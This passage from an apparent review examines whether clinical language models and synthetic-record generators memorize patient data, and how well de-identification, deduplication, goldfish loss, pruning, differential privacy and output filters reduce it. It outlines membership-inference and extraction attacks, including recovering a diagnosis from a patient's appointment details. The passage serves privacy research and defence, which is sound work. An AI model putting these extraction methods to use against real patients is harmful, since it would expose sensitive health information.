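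For patients in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.512 early in training to 0.549 when the model predicted new records best, while for other patients it stayed at chance. Because the labels were random, this small difference is good evidence of memorization.

The memorization was too weak to reveal an individual's label reliably. When the model was best at predicting new records, it gave the correct label a probability above 55% for 30,529 training patients, but it gave the wrong label a probability above 55% for 22,311 others. It gave a label a probability above 75% for only two patients, and that label was wrong for one of them.

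A weak result could mean that the test is insensitive, so the researchers also trained a model on 1,000 patients until it severely overfit. That model recovered the labels almost perfectly (AUROC 1.000), so the test can detect strong memorization. This doesn't show how well the test would find a handful of memorized patients among hundreds of thousands.

Stibbe and colleagues also tested the model without planted labels for recall of depression diagnoses. For 300 training patients and 300 others, all diagnosed with depression, they gave the model the shortest opening that distinguished each record from the rest. At the best point in training, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the others. For similar patients without depression, the figures were 11.0% and 12.0%. The model apparently used some medical clues in the openings but showed no sign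 of recalling anyone's diagnosis. The test could have missed some recall because it generated at most 1,000 tokens, and about a third of the patients had their first depression code later than that in their records.

### Auditing generators of synthetic records

Some models generate synthetic records, invented patient histories that hospitals can share in place of real ones. Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal (2026), in *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs*, argue that developers should test these models for memorization of individual patients too. They compare four generators whose developers had all tested for membership inference and reported results close to chance. The tests were too different to compare. One ignored the order of medical events, while another always labeled the closest half of the records as training data.

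All four developers also reported averages, which can hide a few badly exposed people. Suppose a model had completely memorized the records of 100 of 228,508 patients and nothing about the rest. An attack that ranked those 100 first and guessed at random for everyone else would have an AUROC of about 0.5002.

Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal favor testing recall with random labels because a model may reconstruct real medical events correctly from predictable patterns of care, but it cannot infer a random label that way. Recovering a label is arguably a less direct test than reconstructing events, and they have not yet shown that the patients whose labels a model remembers are also the ones whose records it can reproduce. Their only experiment used the overfit model, where nearly every training patient had a high label score, so they could not examine that relationship.

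### Why the results are milder than for free text

These results look much less alarming than those Li and colleagues and Ronaghi and colleagues reported for clinical notes. But the studies measure different things, and none trained comparable models on the notes and codes of the same patients, so the effect of the format itself is untested.

The amount of training data is a better-supported explanation. The model that Stibbe and colleagues trained on 1,000 patients memorized almost every label, while the same architecture trained on 228,508 patients memorized very little. Going by the reported batch sizes and step counts, both models made several hundred passes over their data, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But the training settings also differed, and the researchers leave a systematic study of model size, data size and training time to future work.

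In *Generative clinical time series models trained on moderate amounts of patient data*, Zhumagambetov, Giesa and colleagues (2026) trained generators of synthetic vital signs and lab results on different numbers of hospital stays from MIMIC-IV. Membership inference worked against some generators trained on small sets but fell to chance above 500 samples. Part of this drop is due to weak attacks, since two of the attacks failed on more than 250 samples even when the researchers gave them the real training data in place of synthetic records.

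A limit on storage could explain why more data helps. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits of information per weight. Dividing that capacity by the number of training tokens gives a rough idea of how much room each model has for the details of individual records:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Capacity per token |
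|---|---|---|---|
| Stibbe and colleagues, 228,508 patients | 49.5 million | 290 million | 0.6 bits |
| The same design, 1,000 patients | 49.5 million | 1.2 million | 151 bits |
| Ronaghi and colleagues, clinical notes | 9 billion | about 1 billion | 32 bits |

A code picked at random from the coded-record model's vocabulary would take about 12 bits to store, though predictable codes need far fewer. By this estimate, the full coded-record model had little room for individual details and the other two had plenty. The figure for the notes model is probably too high, because its weights already held information from earlier training. Nobody has tested the storage explanation on coded records.

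Larger models of coded records won't necessarily memorize more of the average patient. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes models with up to a billion weights and a dataset of 151 billion tokens, which leaves room to memorize an average of only about 0.02 bits per token. A patient with a very unusual record could still be exposed if the model stored that record in more detail than others.

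Identifiers may also matter. The notes Ronaghi and colleagues used repeatedly put the same name and birth date next to the same history, while the coded records contain no names. Each short opening in the depression test was also unique to one patient, but it appeared only once in the record, often far from the diagnosis. Adding a repeated patient identifier to coded records could show how much of the difference such identifiers explain.

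## How much do de-identification and other data preparation prevent?

A developer can remove names and birth dates from clinical notes before training, so the model has no name to connect with a diagnosis. The details on Ms. Keller's appointment card would then match little in the training data.

HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify records, safe harbor and expert determination (Clifford, 2021, *An Analysis Of Protected Health Information Leakage In Deep-Learning Based De-Identification Algorithms*). Under safe harbor, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifiers, including names, birth dates and full ZIP codes. Under expert determination, a qualified person certifies that the risk of re-identification is acceptably low, so how much the hospital must remove depends on the context. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) points out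 that safe harbor carries less legal risk because the law fixes the list, but it can remove facts that researchers need, such as where a patient lives.

### What remains in a de-identified note

Hospitals mostly use software to find identifiers, and it misses some, as Li and colleagues saw when they checked the Yale outputs by hand. Ronaghi and colleagues report that the software works better for some demographic groups than for others. The true miss rate is hard to know because the reference labels used to score these tools also miss identifiers, according to *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI...* (2026). Studies of newer tools built on language models often report near-perfect results, but in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues find problems with reproducing those results and with the loss of clinical information.

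Even perfect de-identification software would leave clues about who a patient is. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a note that has lost its birth date and ZIP code but still mentions that the patient is pregnant and loves dressage. A reader can infer that the patient is a woman and probably lives in a wealthy area. They argue that better software can't solve this, because the medical content that makes a note useful also carries information about the patient's identity.

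To test this, the researchers took 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and removed identifiers with a program called Philter. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict six facts: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighborhood income (above or below the median), and the year and month of the note. It predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time, but sex isn't one of the 18 identifiers and notes usually mention it.

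The borough results are more informative. The AUROC was 0.784 on de-identified notes and 0.828 on the originals, so removing identifiers removed little of the information the model could use. The AUROC with the diagnosis alone was 0.586, only modestly better than guessing. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content the law treats as safe. Some of that risk may instead come from identifiers that Philter missed, or from differences in how clinicians at the system's three sites write their notes.

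The researchers then searched a patient database for people who matched the guesses and picked one at random. At best, they found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as when they guessed the most common value for each fact. They estimate that this would expose about 170 patients in a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV.

They also apply the 0.34% to 278 million city residents and warn that more than 800,000 people could be exposed. This larger estimate is hard to defend. The six facts have 5,760 possible combinations, so guessing all six correctly would leave an average of about three candidates among the roughly 17,000 patients in the attack, but tens of thousands among 278 million people. However, a real attacker could use social media to narrow the candidates instead of picking at random.

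The attack also starts with a note that the attacker already has. An assistant trained on de-identified notes would first have to reproduce one, and someone would then have to work out whose it was. De-identification therefore probably prevents much of the recall that Ronaghi and colleagues found, in which a model given a patient's name and appointment details produced the patient's history. They left testing on de-identified notes to future work.

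### When a trained model counts as anonymous in Europe

HIPAA's two de-identification methods apply to the records, but European regulators also consider what a trained model can reveal. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, advised them in Opinion 28/2024 to judge each model case by case, since a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

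According to webinar slides from the EDPB (2025), a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it. The company responsible has to show with evidence that the likelihood is "insignificant", according to *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. An anonymous model falls outside the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, which covers only personal data.

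The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained would almost certainly fail, because it revealed HIV diagnoses when given only appointment details. A model trained on de-identified notes is more likely to pass, but its developer would still need to test what it reveals.

### Removing repeated text

If a patient's history appears in ten notes instead of one, a model trains on it thirty times instead of three over three passes through the data. Each repetition makes the model more likely to generate that history, so removing duplicates should reduce memorization.

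Deciding what counts as a duplicate is difficult. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) uses a common measure, Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of text fragments that two passages share by the number that appear in either. The paper treats passages as duplicates if they score at least 0.8. Suppose two of Ms. Keller's notes each contain 500 distinct fragments and have 400 in common. Their similarity is 400/600, or 0.67, so both notes stay in the training data even though they share four-fifths of their fragments.

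A lower threshold would catch these notes, but deleting one would also delete whatever was new at that visit. A developer could delete only the pasted passage, but the original would remain. Most of the revealing passages that Ronaghi and colleagues traced to a single patient appeared in only one note, so removing exact copies would not affect them. The researchers did not train a second model without duplicates, so the benefit of removing them from these notes is unknown.

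### Names that appear only in the inputs

A developer fine-tuning a model can also remove identifiers from the answers it is trained to give. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* tests whether the model still memorizes names left in the rest of the training text. Researchers in Munich fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to write follow-up plans, using most of a set of 26,306 German discharge summaries. They masked identifiers in the plans but left them in the rest of each summary.

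The leakage test gave the model the 50 tokens before a name in a training document and checked whether the model continued with that name. An easier version also supplied the name's first letter. A looser count accepted any name from the dataset, even if it belonged to someone else.

Without the first letter, the fine-tuned model produced the correct name about once per run. Across all identifier types, it reproduced 0.60% of identifiers, compared with 0.93% for the original model. As in the Yale experiment, the original model's matches must be guesses or details copied from the prompt. Fine-tuning mainly stopped the model from guessing postal codes.

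The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with three countermeasures. The figures are averages over five runs (three for differential privacy), except those for the original model, which was run once. Quality measures how closely the generated plan matched the doctor's in meaning.

| Training | Quality | Correct names, given the first letter | Different names among them | Any name in the dataset, without the first letter |
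|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.523 | 25 | 15 | 1,940 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 14.0 | 1,562 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 327 |
| Unlearning | 0.700 | 29.0 | 13.8 | 1,631 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 1,343 |

The increase from 25 to 45.6 is weak evidence of memorization. One of the five ordinary runs produced 91 correct names, while the other four produced between 29 and 36. Across seven models of different sizes, fine-tuning raised the number of correct names in the four smallest and lowered it in the three largest. The fine-tuned 1B model assigned higher probabilities to the correct names, which is better evidence, although the researchers did not compare these names with those of patients outside the training data.

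Some of the most alarming counts have little to do with recall. When a prompt described the test as a data-recovery task, the fine-tuned model produced 46,186 names that appear somewhere in the dataset, up from 1,604 in the same run. But the count for the original model, which had no patient names to recall, rose just as sharply, to 45,637.

The study also found that how often a name appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger. This doesn't contradict the results for copied notes, because a doctor's name on hundreds of letters appears next to hundreds of different histories rather than in the same repeated text.

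### How the countermeasures compare

Differential privacy adds noise during training. The other two methods in the table change the model after fine-tuning. For unlearning, the researchers chose a set of names and trained the model to assign them lower probabilities. For preference training, they used pairs of passages, one with the real identifiers and one with placeholders, and trained the model to favor the one with placeholders.

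The researchers say that even the most effective methods cut direct memorization by only about 40%. That may be an overestimate, because leaving out the one ordinary run with 91 names lowers the ordinary average to about 34 and the best reduction to about 20%. The number of different names barely changed under any method. Differential privacy produced far fewer names in the looser count, but that count includes names that were wrong for the document.

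A fourth method, which alternated unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning, made things worse. In the one run reported, the model gave the correct name 2,006 times without being given the first letter, though these answers included only 17 different names.

Preference training looked much better on an 8-billion-parameter model. When given the first letter of a name, the model produced 3 correct names after training, down from 48. Its quality score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. This was a single run, and a model that has learned to write placeholders may still have the names stored.

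Unlearning reduced performance more on a set of 2,553 pathology reports, where the score for extracting tumor information fell from 0.86 to 0.72. Yet ordinary fine-tuning had leaked no correct names there when the model always chose its most likely token. The researchers also tested leakage on different names from the ones they had unlearned, so their results show how far the effect spreads to other people, but not how well unlearning would work for a patient who asked the hospital to remove her.

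### Changing what the model learns to predict

Developers can also limit memorization during training. Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models on public datasets such as news articles and biomedical abstracts. The models usually reproduced more short sequences of four to six tokens before they began reproducing longer passages, so developers could use this increase as a signal to stop training. Stopping at that point reduced memorization with little loss of performance. Penalizing the short matches reduced memorization by up to 40%.

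Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the loss, which is the error that training is designed to reduce. The model still reads those tokens but is not trained to predict them. When it later begins to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each missing token, and a wrong guess can make the following text diverge from the original.

If training skips different tokens in each copy of a repeated passage, the model will learn from one copy what was skipped in another. The developers of Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, therefore used the most recent 50 tokens of text to determine which ones to skip. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apertus skipped 2% of tokens this way. The developers also planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. When the finished models continued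 these passages, their output overlapped with the real text no more than it did for books they had never seen.

Goldfish loss did little harm to performance. In a separate comparison of 8-billion-weight models, the one trained with it matched or beat the standard one on nearly every benchmark. Results for smaller models were mixed.

Near-duplicates can defeat the method. Among 10,672 test passages, the models reproduced 22 almost completely, all from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. Web copies of these works had different line breaks, so the method skipped different tokens in different copies, and the models could learn the whole text by combining them.

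Hernández-Cano and colleagues did not test clinical notes, where copying between visits could cause the same problem. If a doctor pastes a short medication list under a different introduction at each visit, the preceding 50 tokens differ, so the skipped tokens differ too. In a long pasted history, the skipped tokens would match again after 50 identical tokens, until the next edit.

Goldfish loss gives short facts little protection, even when they aren't copied. If it skips 2% of tokens at random during training, about 82% of 10-token lines lose none (0.98^10). A line saying that Ms. Keller has HIV would probably be one of them. Goldfish loss is therefore better at preventing a model from reproducing a whole page than from revealing a diagnosis.

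### Pruning attention heads

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that select which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. Many are redundant, so developers can switch some off in a finished model without retraining it. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) used ordinary text to find heads that GPT-2-XL and two other older models didn't need. They switched those heads off and checked how many known memorized passages each model still reproduced.

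When GPT-2-XL had to continue a 32-token opening for another 32 tokens, switching off 729 of its 1,200 attention heads cut the number of passages it reproduced from 5,540 to 473. Across all three models and both ways of choosing heads, the reductions ranged from 44% to 94%. Switching off the same number of heads at random also reduced copying, but it ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

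GPT-2-XL predicted ordinary text slightly better with the chosen heads turned off. But Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured this on the same benchmark they had used to choose the heads, so other abilities may have suffered. They did not test clinical text, so a hospital would need to check whether a pruned model could still identify drug interactions. They also counted only exact copies produced by always taking the most likely token, and they warn that a lower count does not guarantee privacy. A pruned model might no longer reproduce a sentence from Ms. Keller's note but still reveal that she has HIV.

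## What does differential privacy guarantee, and what does it cost?

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a training procedure produces, and the limit holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Removing duplicates, skipping tokens and switching off attention heads all reduce copying, but researchers can only measure the reduction in tests, and a better attack might recover more than those tests did.

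Imagine training a model twice, once with Ms. Keller's record in the data and once without it. Training involves chance, so each version of the data could lead to many different models. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Let S be the set of models that write that Ms. Keller has HIV when given her appointment details. Suppose training without her record produces a model in S 10% of the time. At ε = 1, training with her record produces one at most 27% of the time, plus δ. A smaller ε brings the two figures closer, and when ε and δ are both 0, her record makes no difference.

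The δ term allows probabilities to exceed the limit set by ε by a small amount. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published one random patient's record could satisfy the definition.

Ted's blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the idea with a survey about illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer yes or no based on the second flip. A drug user says yes 75% of the time and anyone else says yes 25% of the time, a ratio of three, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.1. One person's yes proves little, but if 400 of 1,000 people say yes, the researcher can subtract the random answers and estimate that about 30% use drugs.

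### How training adds the noise

Language models learn from gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error on a piece of text. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of examples, so one unusual record can have a large effect on the model. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), limits that effect:

1. Draw a random batch in which every record has the same small chance of appearing.
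2. Compute a separate gradient for each record.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, by dividing it by max(1, length/C). If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to 1 and a gradient of length 0.4 stays the same.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is the noise multiplier. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.
5. Add this step's privacy cost to a running account.

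Developers have to track the total privacy loss because each training step can reveal a little more. Ted shows that publishing the results of two independent procedures, each with a guarantee of ε, gives a combined guarantee of 2ε. Adding up ε over thousands of training steps would give a very large total, so developers use software that calculates a tighter bound. The calculation takes into account that most records are absent from any given batch.

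Large datasets therefore need less noise. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe an open Google model with a billion weights, trained with differential privacy from the start. They used a noise multiplier of 0.61 for 100,000 steps and reached ε = 2. Their dataset was so large that any one piece of text had only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of appearing in a batch. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained the much smaller GPT-2 on a small set of invented facts. For that model, a multiplier of 0.5 gave ε = 30 and 0.7 gave ε = 13. A single hospital would also need more noise than Google to reach the same ε.

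### What ε means for one patient

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that Ms. Keller's record was in the training data. They then examine the model as closely as they like. With δ set to zero, the highest probability they can justify afterward is:

e^ε × p / (e^ε × p + 1 − p)

where p is the starting probability, here 0.01.

| ε | e^ε | Highest justified probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
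| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 35.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 80.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% |

Revealing that a patient was in the data can itself be harmful. Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on patients with at least one of six sensitive diagnoses, so anyone who learned that Ms. Keller was among them would learn that she had one of those diagnoses.

*Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* (Kulynych) reports that an ε below 10 is conventionally considered acceptable for machine learning. According to the table, an ε of 8 would let an attacker go from a vague suspicion to near certainty. The convention is easier to defend because real attackers usually gain much less certainty than the table allows.

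### Why attacks fall short of the limit

One reason is that the limit assumes an extremely strong attacker, who may know every record in the dataset except the target's. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* points out that for DP-SGD, the attacker may also watch and tamper with the model during training. A person typing questions into a medical assistant can do none of this. The same paper notes that ε = 4 can't rule out an attack in theory, but training at that level defeats attacks in many practical settings.

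A single ε also leaves out much of what is known about the noise. Kulynych examines a DP-SGD run with ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. Those two numbers alone don't rule out an attacker who is almost never wrong about who was in the data. A full analysis of the same run shows that an attacker with equal false positive and false negative rates must be wrong about a fifth of the time. If someone had a 1% chance of being in the data, a "yes" from that attacker would raise it to only about 4%.

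An attacker who waits for stronger evidence can do better. By the same analysis, an attacker who allows only one false alarm per 1,000 outsiders could still identify about 6% of the patients in the data, and a "yes" would raise the suspicion that someone is in the data from 1% to about 39%. So the protection at ε = 8 is much better than the table suggests, but some patients could still be exposed.

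Kulynych recommends reporting μ, a different measure that describes the whole range of possible attacks on DP-SGD. Reporting μ also makes comparisons safer, because a procedure with ε = 6 can be less private than one with ε = 8 if its δ is larger.

The protection also depends on what the attacker is trying to learn. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) limits an attacker's chance of success based on what that chance would have been without seeing the model. Someone guessing a random nine-digit number, like the one Carlini and colleagues planted, starts with a one-in-a-billion chance. Even at ε = 8, seeing a differentially private model could raise that to only about three in a million. A diagnosis has far fewer possible values than a patient number, so the same ε protects it less.

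Tests on clinical language models have found little leakage from those trained with differential privacy, but some of the attacks were weak. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (Dufour and Duncan, 2025) reports an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52 for attacks on every private model, and only 0.57 for the attack on the model trained without differential privacy. An attack that barely works on an unprotected model can't show whether ε = 2 is safer than ε = 6, and Dufour and Duncan found no consistent difference between them.

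### A note or a patient

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and the developer decides what a record is. Many developers choose a single training example, such as one note. But patients in the data used by Ronaghi and colleagues averaged 14 notes each. If training guarantees ε = 1 for each note, it guarantees only ε = 14 for a patient with 14 notes, because each note removed adds 1 to ε. At ε = 14, the limit would allow a 1% suspicion to become 99.99%.

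The δ term grows even faster. Under the general formula for groups of records, going from one note to 14 at ε = 1 multiplies δ by about 700,000. A per-note δ of 0.00001 would become 7. Since no probability can exceed 1, the formula would guarantee that patient no protection.

Patients with the most notes, who are often the sickest, get the weakest protection. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) examines two remedies. The first limits the number of records per person and makes the guarantee for each record stricter. To guarantee ε = 1 for a patient with 14 notes, a developer would need ε of about 0.07 and a correspondingly small δ for each note. The second changes DP-SGD to sample patients instead of notes and clip each patient's combined gradient. A patient with 60 notes then gets the same guarantee as one with two, though the model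 may learn less from the longer history.

VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which can be less than one clinical note. Some documents could also appear up to seven times in its training data, with each copy counted separately. The notes that Ronaghi and colleagues used contain about 37,000 tokens per patient, or 36 sequences. Training on them with ε = 2 per sequence would guarantee only ε = 72 for the average patient.

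Vendors can make strong privacy claims without stating the terms of the guarantee. The US standards agency NIST gives the example of a company promising that nobody could re-identify a person in its database, and has published guidelines for judging such claims. A hospital would need to know the values of ε and δ and whether the guarantee covers a single note or all of a patient's records.

### Accuracy on clinical tasks

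The most encouraging clinical result comes from radiology. In *Learning to Diagnose Privately*, Bhattacharjee, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small BERT models to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, in chest X-ray reports. They trained on 20,883 reports and merged reports from the same patient, which brings the guarantee closer to protecting each patient rather than each report. They measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

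At ε = 10, the best private model scored 0.89. The same kind of training without differential privacy scored 0.90, so the noise lowered the score by only about 0.01. But both used LoRA, which helps private training because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so fewer weights need noise. Training all the weights without differential privacy scored 0.96, so a hospital that switched from that method to private training would see its score drop by about 0.07. The researchers also tested ε at 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and accuracy fell as the guarantee became stricter.

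The scores are high partly because the test is easy. Correctly reporting that a finding is absent raises the score, and most findings are absent in any one report. Another model also produced the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model, not with radiologists.

The privacy figure also needs caution. The paper's formula for the noise multiplier is 1.25/ε, which gives 0.125 at ε = 10 however long training lasts. Each training step adds to the privacy loss, so the true ε could be much higher than 10 if the researchers used the formula as printed.

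Differential privacy reduces performance much more in diagnosis coding. Dufour and Duncan trained models to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. Every final model had a billion weights. Without differential privacy, the F1 score was 0.521. The table shows the scores for three private methods, with ε counted per note.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
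|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on the final model | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Learning from larger private models | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |
| Training on private synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |

With DP-SGD at ε = 6, the model got about 12 of the 50 yes-or-no coding decisions wrong for each summary, compared with 5 without differential privacy. At ε = 2, it got about 17 wrong. The average summary has only 4.5 of these codes, so a hospital could hardly use a coding tool that makes this many mistakes.

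The best score came from training two larger models privately, then training the final model on their synthetic notes and predictions. The final model was not trained on any real records. Anything computed from a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee, provided it doesn't use the private data again. The two larger models were trained on real records, so each could use only half of the total ε. When the total was 2, half was too little, and training one model directly worked better. The method also took 38 to 49 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5 to 10 for direct private training and 3 without privacy.

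These scores may understate what private training can do. To save computing time, Dufour and Duncan used only the first 512 tokens of each summary, about a sixth of the average text. They also ran each method once and did little tuning.

The amount of training data may affect how much differential privacy reduces performance as much as the method does. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, differential privacy reduced performance only slightly on the German discharge summaries, but on the much smaller set of pathology reports it cut the score from 0.86 to 0.55 at ε = 6.

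### Private synthetic notes

A hospital could also use differential privacy to create synthetic notes and share them instead of the originals. Dufour and Duncan got little benefit from this, and their scores barely changed when they relaxed ε. They conclude that the generated notes had lost too much clinical information.

Wu, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies*. Their system writes a note one section at a time from a list of medical terms, such as "diarrhea" and "vancomycin". They tested it at ε = 2, 5 and 8 and found that models trained on the synthetic notes performed about as well as models trained on real ones.

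The lists of terms come from real notes and can identify patients too. In a large sample from MIMIC-IV, Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the notes contained at least one medical term that appeared in no other note. They offer a separate, optional privacy step for the terms. If a hospital skips it, the guarantee covers the notes used to train the generator but not the patients whose terms are used as prompts.

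### Lost facts and invented ones

Differential privacy can also make a model less accurate about the world. The table compares VaultGemma's percentage scores with those of Gemma 3 1B, a similar Google model without differential privacy, and a 2019 version of GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
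| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe VaultGemma as roughly equal to ordinary models from five years earlier, but they found no memorization. When given the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some.

When a model trained with differential privacy fails to learn a fact, it may make one up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on more than 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some on AI products newer than its original training data. They then had it write articles on those products and checked each claim with software. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% for the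 model before fine-tuning.

Human reviewers saw the same pattern in a smaller sample. Among the more accurate articles, the original Wikipedia text supported 54% of the claims from the ordinary model but only 32% of those from the private model at ε = 16.

The researchers suggest that noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They did not test clinical notes, but in a medical assistant the same effect could replace a recalled drug with an invented one. Ms. Keller's letter would then reveal less about her but might be more dangerous to follow.

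### Rare diseases and small groups

DP-SGD puts the same limit on every patient's influence and adds the same amount of noise whether a pattern appears in ten patients or ten thousand. The noise can easily hide a pattern found in only ten. For a disease with three known patients, protecting those patients almost directly conflicts with learning about the disease from their notes.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues measured how often a fact must recur before a model trained with differential privacy learns it. They trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At ε = 13 or below, the model failed to learn even those facts, after seeing them 900 times in total. A larger model with more training data might need fewer repetitions,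 so these results don't set a minimum number of patients for a real disease.

Knowledge from earlier training seems to survive private fine-tuning better. In the researchers' tests, it made no significant difference to GPT-J's accuracy on older Wikipedia articles. A developer could therefore teach a model about rare diseases from textbooks and published cases first, then use private training only for the hospital's own notes.

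There is little clinical evidence on rare diseases. In Dufour and Duncan's experiment, training on synthetic notes at ε = 6 lowered the F1 score for high blood pressure from 0.73 to 0.59. For acid reflux, the least common of the ten codes they report separately, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.23. But acid reflux appeared in 5,422 training notes, so it is far from rare.

The loss of usefulness may also be greater for some groups of patients than for others. In *SynthTextEval*, Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025) found that real notes and ordinary synthetic notes were generally more useful for training other models than synthetic notes generated at ε = 8. They also cite earlier research in which synthetic data improved accuracy more for some groups than for others. A hospital that reported only average accuracy could miss such a gap, so their software also compares a model's accuracy across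 groups, such as those defined by race or gender.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy applies to the training procedure, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular answer is safe to show. A model trained this way could still write that Ms. Keller has HIV, by chance, from a clue in the prompt, or from a connected chart, and nothing in the output would mark the sentence as risky.

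Differential privacy also allows a model to make correct guesses from medical knowledge. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues, describes useful information about the population as something a private analysis should reveal. If a model learns from thousands of patients that people with a very low count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, often have the virus, it can apply that pattern to Ms. Keller whether or not her record was in the data. She may consider the guess an invasion of privacy, but her own record didn't cause it.

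Private fine-tuning protects only the data used at that stage. If a hospital starts with a model that has already memorized a patient's story from a news article or a leaked record, adding noise during fine-tuning doesn't remove that memory. Retraining on the same patient's data also adds to the risk. If a hospital trains a new model each year for five years, and each one guarantees ε = 2 for that patient, the five together give a weaker guarantee of ε = 10 by simple addition.

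Even an accurate patient-level guarantee fully protects a patient only if all of their information is in their own record, and relatives' records often mention it too. A note in the record of Ms. Keller's sister might say that the sister is worried about Ms. Keller's HIV treatment, and removing Ms. Keller's record would leave that sentence in place. If the same fact appears in her record and those of three relatives, a guarantee of ε = 1 per patient weakens to ε = 4 for that fact. Hospitals would have to find such mentions to know how strong the protection is, and software that searches for a patient's name would miss a note that says only "her sister".

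## Can a filter outside the model catch recalled patient details?

A filter is separate software that checks an assistant's answer before the user sees it, so it could catch patient details that the model memorized despite precautions during training. It can search the answer for text that matches the training notes, look for names and other protected health information (PHI), or compare the probability the model assigns to the answer's text with that of a second model that never saw the records.

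### Blocking text from the training notes

The simplest matching filter waits for a complete answer, searches for it in the training text, and makes the model try again if it finds a match. This can fail when the model is so certain of a memorized passage that it writes the same thing every time. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter called MemFree, which checks each token as the model generates it:

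1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The filter adds this token to the previous nine and looks up the ten-token sequence in an index of the training text.
3. If the sequence is there, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

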